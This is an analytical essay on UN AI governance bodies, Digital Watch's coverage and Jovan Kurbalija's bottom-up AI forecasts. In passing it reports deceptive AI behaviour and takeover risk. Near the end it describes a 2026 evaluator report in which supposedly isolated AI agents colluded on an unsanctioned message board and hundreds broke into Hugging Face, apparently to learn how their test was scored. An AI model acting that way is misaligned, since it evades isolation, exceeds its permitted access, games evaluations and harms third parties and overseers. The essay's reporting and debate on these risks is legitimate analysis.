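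The General Assembly appointed experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports the vote correctly. It is probably a rewrite of a UN account, UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), because it closely follows that account's order and quotations. It adds the number of applicants and a quotation from Guterres.

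Digital Watch's rewrite of the UN account left out useful information. In the UN account, the American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and argued that the UN should keep to its core missions instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Of this, Digital Watch kept only the complaint about "overreach". It mentioned Ukraine's concern about a conflict of interest but not the reason, that the expert Russia nominated allegedly helped to run a leading state-owned bank. It also omitted Britain's request that the Panel publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. But it included two appointments to a UN inspection unit and the unpaid dues of Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which have nothing to do with AI.

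### The Panel's first report

The Panel, co-chaired by Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and warns that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

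CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its first preliminary report* (2026) explains these points clearly, along with the Panel's view that AI's benefits will go mainly to places that already have skills, data and strong institutions. But it understates how worried the co-chairs are. In the United Nations press release (2026), Bengio refers to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" and says that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. CADE reduced this to a remark that AI is moving faster than science and governments, and omitted Ressa's statement that the risks "to our species" are too high.

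The timeline in the UN Geneva newsroom's *AI Governance* (UNOG Newsroom, 2026) makes the opposite mistake by attributing to the whole Panel a warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". In the press release, those words are Bengio's, and he uses them to describe what science cannot rule out. A diplomat who wants to quote the Panel on this subject should use the report itself.

### The Geneva meeting of July 2026

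The Dialogue formally launched at a meeting in New York in September 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) dates the launch to 25 September, while the site's calendar entry, *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), gives 23 September. The first full meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week as the WSIS Forum and AI for Good, the ITU's annual AI summit.

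Attendance figures for the Dialogue differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. One figure may be for registrations and the other for attendance.

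Before the meeting, Digital Watch published items on the preparations and an event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), with the programme and its four themes: AI's opportunities and social effects, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), on a site about digital trade and development, has the same text and lists eleven sessions under the heading "Session reports". The list runs from the opening ceremony to the closing plenary, which suggests a plan to cover each session but doesn't show how accurate the reports are.

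CUTS International, a research and advocacy group founded in India, instead summarised each day in a short bulletin. *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) is quicker to read than a set of session reports and includes some useful details. It notes, for example, that Guterres repeated the UN's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, even though military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate.

The bulletin is less accurate with names and titles. It identifies the co-chairs as Héctor Enrique Jaime Calderón López and Tanel Sepp. ITU (2026) instead lists Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and both spoke to the press at the opening. CUTS may have confused the ambassadors with colleagues who stood in for them. The bulletin also calls Khaled El-Enany, the head of UNESCO, an assistant director-general.

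CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 02* (2026) names no speakers and uses phrases such as "participants agreed". In one passage it says existing institutions reduce the need for new ones, as if this were the general view. But the co-chairs' September summary says that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". CADE's article on the summary also leaves out this disagreement. It reports the areas of "emerging convergence", such as the need to build AI capacity in developing countries.

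Session reports with named speakers would be more useful to a diplomat than either, provided the names are correct. Another option is the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), in which five civil society coalitions set out their priorities and recommendations after the meeting.

### Plans for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs on 16 October 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) names them as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Panel has started to publish thematic briefs, and its first full report is due in time for the meeting.

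Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that they must also produce the "common understandings" in time for the Compact's review in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, under the clause that first appeared in Rev3. The experts' terms run until February 2029, so the Assembly could decide this about halfway through them.

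### Other AI processes

The Panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI, so anyone who follows only them will miss the talks on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch tracks those talks separately, along with the WSIS+20 review, which ended in December 2025, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It has also covered the Security Council's AI debates since the first in July 2023. In late 2025 the front page, *All Updates*, carried an essay on AI in warfare next to an analysis of leaked drafts of a European Commission proposal. The Commission published the proposal, which included changes to the EU AI Act, on 19 November.

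Much of the rest is session reports, including several on technical standards for AI. Digital Watch covered a discussion of the Scientific Panel at India's AI summit on 20 February 2026, eight days after the vote, under the title *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026; misspelling in the original). Its report on an ITU session in July 2025, *AI Governance Dialogue*, lists the co-chairs as "Anne Bouvereau" and "Majed al-Mezmar". They had signed their own statement, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025), as Bouverot and Al Mesmar. A reader who searches the site for Bouverot's name could miss the report because of the misspelling.

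### Swiss interests and independence

Switzerland stood to gain from the 2025 resolution, because the drafts determined how often the Dialogue would meet in Geneva. The co-facilitators removed the rotation between Geneva and New York in Rev2 and restored it in Rev3. CADE reported the first change and Digital Watch the second, each in a sentence or two among many other points and without comment. The errors in the comparisons do not favour Geneva either. This coverage is better evidence of neutrality than the promises Swiss officials made at the platform's launch.

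News about events in Geneva is less detached. Digital Watch's *ITU to host AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva* relies on an announcement by the Swiss authorities, but it says so and mostly gives dates and places. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026) reads more like promotion. It notes that Switzerland is a co-convener, praises the city's "longstanding position as a hub for international dialogue" and presents the week as an "emerging model of AI diplomacy". The site's footer discloses the Swiss funding, but a reader who arrives at an article from a search engine could easily miss it.

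The article on the February vote is a harder case. Switzerland had joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel, and Digital Watch introduced the appointments as "a decisive step" but cut the United States' reasons for opposing them. Although the effect on an American reader would be much the same either way, hasty editing is a likelier explanation than Swiss influence, because Digital Watch also cut the details of concerns raised by Ukraine and Britain, which both supported the Panel.

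The platform argues that it is neutral because it accepts no money with conditions, draws on experts from around the world and gives readers the documents to check its work. The last reason is the strongest, especially for the draft comparisons, which anyone can check by putting two UN texts side by side. The documents are less help in checking event coverage, where bias would show mainly in which criticisms the editors left out. The 2027 AI summit in Geneva will be a harder test of the platform's neutrality, because any criticism of how the summit is run will also be criticism of the government that pays for the site.

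## What Jovan Kurbalija argues about AI, and how it has held up

Jovan Kurbalija argues that institutions should build AI systems from their own knowledge and keep those systems under their own control, an approach he calls bottom-up AI. Diplo develops DiploAI along these lines and teaches diplomats to build similar tools. Digital Watch publishes Kurbalija's yearly forecasts.

### Knowledge against data

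Privacy law protects data, such as a person's name or medical record, but Kurbalija considers data only the raw material for knowledge. He argues that people lose knowledge itself to large AI systems, including the insights and judgement they form when they work and talk together. He used the January 2026 webinar as an example. If someone there had turned on an AI summariser, the company running it would have captured the speakers' reasoning along with their words.

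Foreign ministry staff have a lot of this kind of knowledge, such as why they gave up a demand in the last negotiation and which partners kept their promises. Digital Watch's report on a UN trade and development session in December 2023 records Kurbalija's view that a ministry's way of framing and solving problems is an asset it should preserve. Diplomats who paste drafts and notes into an outside chatbot every day may gradually be giving that asset away.

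Kurbalija had made the same case two months earlier at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto. According to the forum's published captions, he compared the loss of knowledge to what Google and Facebook had done with personal data a decade before. By 2026 he was warning of "techno-slavery", in which people lose the right to make their own choices. The term is too strong for a service that a ministry can cancel, although cancelling gets harder once staff have forgotten how to work without it.

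The argument also depends on an affordable alternative. Kurbalija said in Kyoto that the big companies were running out of good text to train on, so quality would soon matter more than quantity. A small institution with carefully annotated documents could then build something useful on top of a free model. He also doubts that most people need the largest systems. Over Christmas he analysed his own writing and found a vocabulary of three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue. He asked why an assistant for that should need a giant data centre.

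Kurbalija sums up bottom-up AI as "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable". He used the phrase at the IGF in December 2024, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024), and again in January 2026. He thinks bottom-up AI is good news for poorer countries. If he were prime minister of "Ruritania", he said, he would spend money on schools, local knowledge and open-source platforms, and would not worry about lacking a national language model.

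The Kyoto session also promoted a "right to be humanly imperfect". Kurbalija argued that people cannot beat machines at optimisation, so they should protect some room for laziness, mistakes and reflection. He pointed out that the British invented football and tennis when some of them had plenty of free time, though he admitted that other people were doing the work. In 2024 he added rights to disconnect and to stay anonymous. The idea of a right to imperfection is appealing, but it is unclear who would have to respect it or what would violate it.

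### How Diplo acts on the argument

Diplo was experimenting with AI in policy work well before ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019) describes a two-part plan that Kurbalija presented. AI would help people manage the complexity of AI regulation, and technology companies would feed neural networks as much human knowledge as possible to see what "new social contract" they generated. Since many cultures pass on knowledge orally, Diplo planned to find partners who would write it down. Audience members asked how anyone could choose the material objectively. Kurbalija replied that full objectivity was impossible and promised transparency instead. The first stage was due to start in early 2020 and last about six months, but it is unclear whether the project ever produced a social contract.

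A classroom test in 2023 was more modest and probably more useful. Sorina Teleanu had 25 students at the College of Europe negotiate a mock Global Digital Compact for about ten days. Diplo's team in Belgrade gave each of the five delegations an AI adviser that drew on internet policy documents and the submissions to the real negotiation. The students found that the advisers helped them polish their wording and learn their own country's positions, but agreed that they could not simply trust the advisers' output.

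The main course is now the AI Apprenticeship, in which participants learn about AI by building a chatbot on a subject they know. Kurbalija says a first version takes five minutes and a good one at least two months. According to Digital Watch's *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning*, Diplo ran three editions in 2025, one of them for international organisations in Geneva, and shortened many of its other online courses from eight weeks to four. Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* advertises the September 2027 edition at €990 for nine weeks, with four to six hours of study a week. That edition needs at least 15 applications to go ahead.

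The evidence of results is thin. Staff at the Swiss foreign ministry, the World Health Organization and the West African bloc ECOWAS praised an earlier version of Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course*, but Diplo chose the quotations. Several participants say they feel more confident, but none describes a chatbot that their institution now uses. The number of such chatbots still running a year later would be a much better test of whether bottom-up AI is as practical as Kurbalija says.

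### How independent a local system is

A participant named Parminder raised the best objection at the December 2023 session. Even a small system usually starts from a model that another organisation has trained on huge amounts of data, so it inherits that model's patterns and biases. Parminder also thought that big systems generally defeat small ones and that the small ones would need help from public policy. Kurbalija replied that scaling up was a matter of political will. His reply does not address the inherited bias, which remains even when a ministry runs the model on its own computers.

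A second problem with retrieval-augmented generation, the method DiploAI uses, is that it sends the retrieved passages to a language model. If the model runs on the institution's own server, the passages stay there. If OpenAI or another provider hosts the model, each question sends the most relevant parts of the collection to that provider, and the institution has to rely on its contract to limit what the provider does with them.

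Diplo uses both kinds of model, so it only partly follows its own advice. In January, Kurbalija estimated that Diplo had close to 500 API connections, which let one program use another, and called them "a huge vulnerability". He also wants common standards so that users can move an AI system from one company's platform to another's. When the moderator asked whether the apprentices' chatbots could be moved this way, he said they were interoperable within Diplo's system.

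The argument still holds, because an institution that keeps its documents and annotations in good order can switch to a different model later, while one that leaves everything in a company's chat history may not be able to. But "build your own AI" is a matter of degree, and a ministry should ask which parts it would really control.

### What Kurbalija rejects about extinction risk

Kurbalija objects to the priority given to the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and to the way companies talk about that risk. In January 2026 he said he did not know whether AI could cause extinction, and that he was "a bit skeptical" about superintelligence.

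He has held this position since at least 2023. In Kyoto he found it strange that company heads were warning politicians about a technology they were still paying to develop, and said they should "stop investing in it if it is too dangerous". He acknowledged competition might explain this, but suspected the company heads wanted rules on future "capabilities" because such rules would keep out rivals and leave their own current products alone.

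The fullest statement came in early November, a week after the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Kurbalija, in *How can we deal with AI risks?*, sorted the risks by time:

- **Short term:** job losses, fake content, misuse in education and new cybersecurity threats.
- **Medium term:** a few companies controlling AI knowledge, perhaps within five to ten years.
- **Long term:** extinction and other threats to humanity's survival.

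He wanted governments to address all of them, and suggested borrowing scenario planning and the precautionary principle from climate policy. He complained that the summit's declaration had concentrated on the long term and mentioned short-term risks only in passing. The complaint was only partly fair, because the declaration singled out cybersecurity and disinformation, which resemble items on his short-term list.

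His language became sharper at the IGF session that Digital Watch's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024) dates to 17 December 2024. Kurbalija, who was born in a socialist country, compared warnings about the distant future to the communist promise of an ideal society in 30 or 40 years if people stopped asking questions now. He said he was caricaturing a bit. In January 2026 he likened the debate about superintelligence to distracting a crying baby, and said the main issue was whether the people who own AI would rule everyone else.

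Others hold similar views. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when today's models already need governing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks job losses and concentrated power, which people can already observe, above the speculative danger of a misaligned superintelligence.

### The case for putting severe risks first

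Sorting risks by time is questionable because it assumes extinction is far away. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His estimate would put extinction in the same period as the monopolies Kurbalija lists as a medium-term risk.

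A researcher who worked on "Gradual Disempowerment", a theory of how people could lose control to AI step by step, goes further in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future. The researcher says extinction may be "more likely than not" and argues for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct."

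The Scientific Panel's warning about waiting for clear evidence is another reason not to postpone the subject. A treaty on dangerous AI would also need years of preparation by the kind of diplomats Diplo trains. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student report from Geneva's Graduate Institute, describes the existing diplomatic processes as slow, fragmented and held back by low trust.

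Kurbalija's suspicion of companies is reasonable, and many people shared it in September. Axios reported that critics saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it have a motive to exaggerate. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. A ban on more powerful AI would also hurt the companies' business.

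Heeding the warnings also never required governments to ignore jobs or education. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent people called for extinction risk to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already prepare for those while running schools and labour markets.

The two sides are closer than Kurbalija's jokes suggest. In January, the moderator said that AI might not need to become superintelligent if people grew dumb enough by handing over their thinking, and Kurbalija called this the critical point. That concern is close to the idea of gradual disempowerment. His concern about a few companies controlling knowledge is sound whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction from AI. His advice to keep extinction "on the radar" while dealing with today's problems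 was defensible in 2023, but looks too relaxed after the events of 2026.

### The January 2026 forecast

Kurbalija gave his forecast on 8 January 2026 under ten headings, a structure he said Diplo had used for at least six years. Most of it describes broad trends, such as a more fragmented internet, that are hard to judge right or wrong. Five claims about the technology are specific enough to check.

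Kurbalija's prediction that AI will become a commodity is half right. He pointed to Apple, which he said had slowed work on its own language model because thousands already existed. Adequate AI has become very cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, found that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's larger Muse Wonder, which scored 44 on the same index as Ember's 36. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, so buyers who need the best model cannot treat the products as interchangeable.

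**Small models will run locally.** Kurbalija expected small models to run on institutions' servers in 2026 and was willing to bet that they would run on phones too. He was right, but the prediction was easy, since Google had already released Gemma 3n, an open model designed for phones, in 2025. He thought it mattered more whether a personal AI would stay under its owner's control or connect to a central system. In 2026, personal AI moved toward central systems, as he had feared. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's personal agent in a month and a half.

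**Open source will be a major battleground.** This has mostly held up. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the leading closed models by some months. They are good enough for much of a ministry's routine work, such as searching and summarising its own files. The European Commission was also preparing a strategy for open-source software at the start of the year.

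**Language models are reaching a plateau.** This was wrong. Kurbalija said that companies could add more Nvidia chips but would not get better answers. (The transcript has "platform", almost certainly a mishearing of "plateau".) According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the leading models scored under 1% on that reasoning test when it launched in March, while people could solve all of it. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI also appeared that month, and on 2 December Anthropic posted Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades. The answers clearly improved, though better training methods may deserve as much credit as extra chips.

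**Agents will not be the critical development.** This prediction was also wrong. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and Kurbalija expected them to spread slowly because organisations take time to change. His doubt was understandable at the time. Five days later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected fully autonomous AI to enter the workforce in 2025, but this had not happened.

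In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many institutions find the open models that bottom-up AI depends on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

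Kurbalija's reasoning about slow adoption helps explain why software releases have grown less than coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Kurbalija's security forecast was better than his technology forecast. He warned that the connections people use to build agents were possible back doors for attackers and that hardly anyone was discussing them. He was right to worry about connected AI tools, though he pictured people attacking through them and did not mention agents that attack on their own.

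### Whether Diplo reviews its forecasts

At the end of the webinar, Kurbalija promised that Digital Watch would monitor the predictions and participants' questions every month, and the moderator said DiploAI would help. Diplo does not seem to have published any such follow-up by early December.

An earlier forecast shows why a review would be useful. Digital Watch's *12 digital governance and diplomacy trends of 2023* predicted "less hype – more impact" and said the year would not start with a "next big thing", though it noted that AI had kept its momentum while other fashionable technologies faded. But by October 2023 Kurbalija was calling the previous December to February the "winter of excitement" over ChatGPT. The nearest thing to a review is Digital Watch's *2023 Recap of AI developments*, which went back over the year's trends and used the heading "Less hype, more impact" again.

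Both forecasts underestimated how fast AI would advance. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they give readers reason to be wary if Kurbalija says in the next forecast that something is mostly hype.

### An advocate in charge of a neutral observatory

Digital Watch gives its director's opinions a lot of space. Its weekly newsletter issue *Looking ahead* (2026) presented the forecast as "our annual outlook", with insights from the Executive Director. It said that individuals and companies should ideally build their own AI. It left out the claims about a plateau and about agents, so subscribers who skipped the webinar missed the two predictions that turned out worst. It also repeated "Cloudy" for Claude, which suggests the editors worked from the machine transcript.

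News coverage has the same problem. Digital Watch's *Diplo Foundation explores AI's ethical and philosophical challenges at IGF 2024* (2024) reports Kurbalija's views and a demonstration of Diplo's AI tools favourably, but does not mention that Diplo runs the site. Some unrelated items, such as Digital Watch's *Emerging AI trends that will define 2026*, end with an invitation to ask Diplo's chatbot. Kurbalija has talked about selling AI reporting to governments, so such coverage is free advertising for a possible business.

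The best defence is that the GIP promised to be impartial between countries, and bottom-up AI favours no country or company. Bottom-up AI would even reduce demand for a central service, including one from Diplo. Building AI also gives the staff practical knowledge that most commentators lack. The news desk does not simply follow the director's views. For example, Digital Watch's *Tariffs and AI top the agenda for US CEOs over the next three years* reported that 86% of surveyed chief executives planned to add AI agents to their teams within a year.

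This works well for the comparisons of UN drafts, where Kurbalija's opinions can have little effect on the result. It works less well for the newsletter, which also took a position on the dispute between the European Union and American technology companies. On whether a country can regulate content on its own soil, the newsletter said, "The answer is yes". Many governments would agree, but a neutral observatory would normally attribute that answer to someone. Digital Watch could fix most of this by putting Kurbalija's name on the forecast, labelling it as opinion and stating that Diplo makes AI tools of the kind he recommends.
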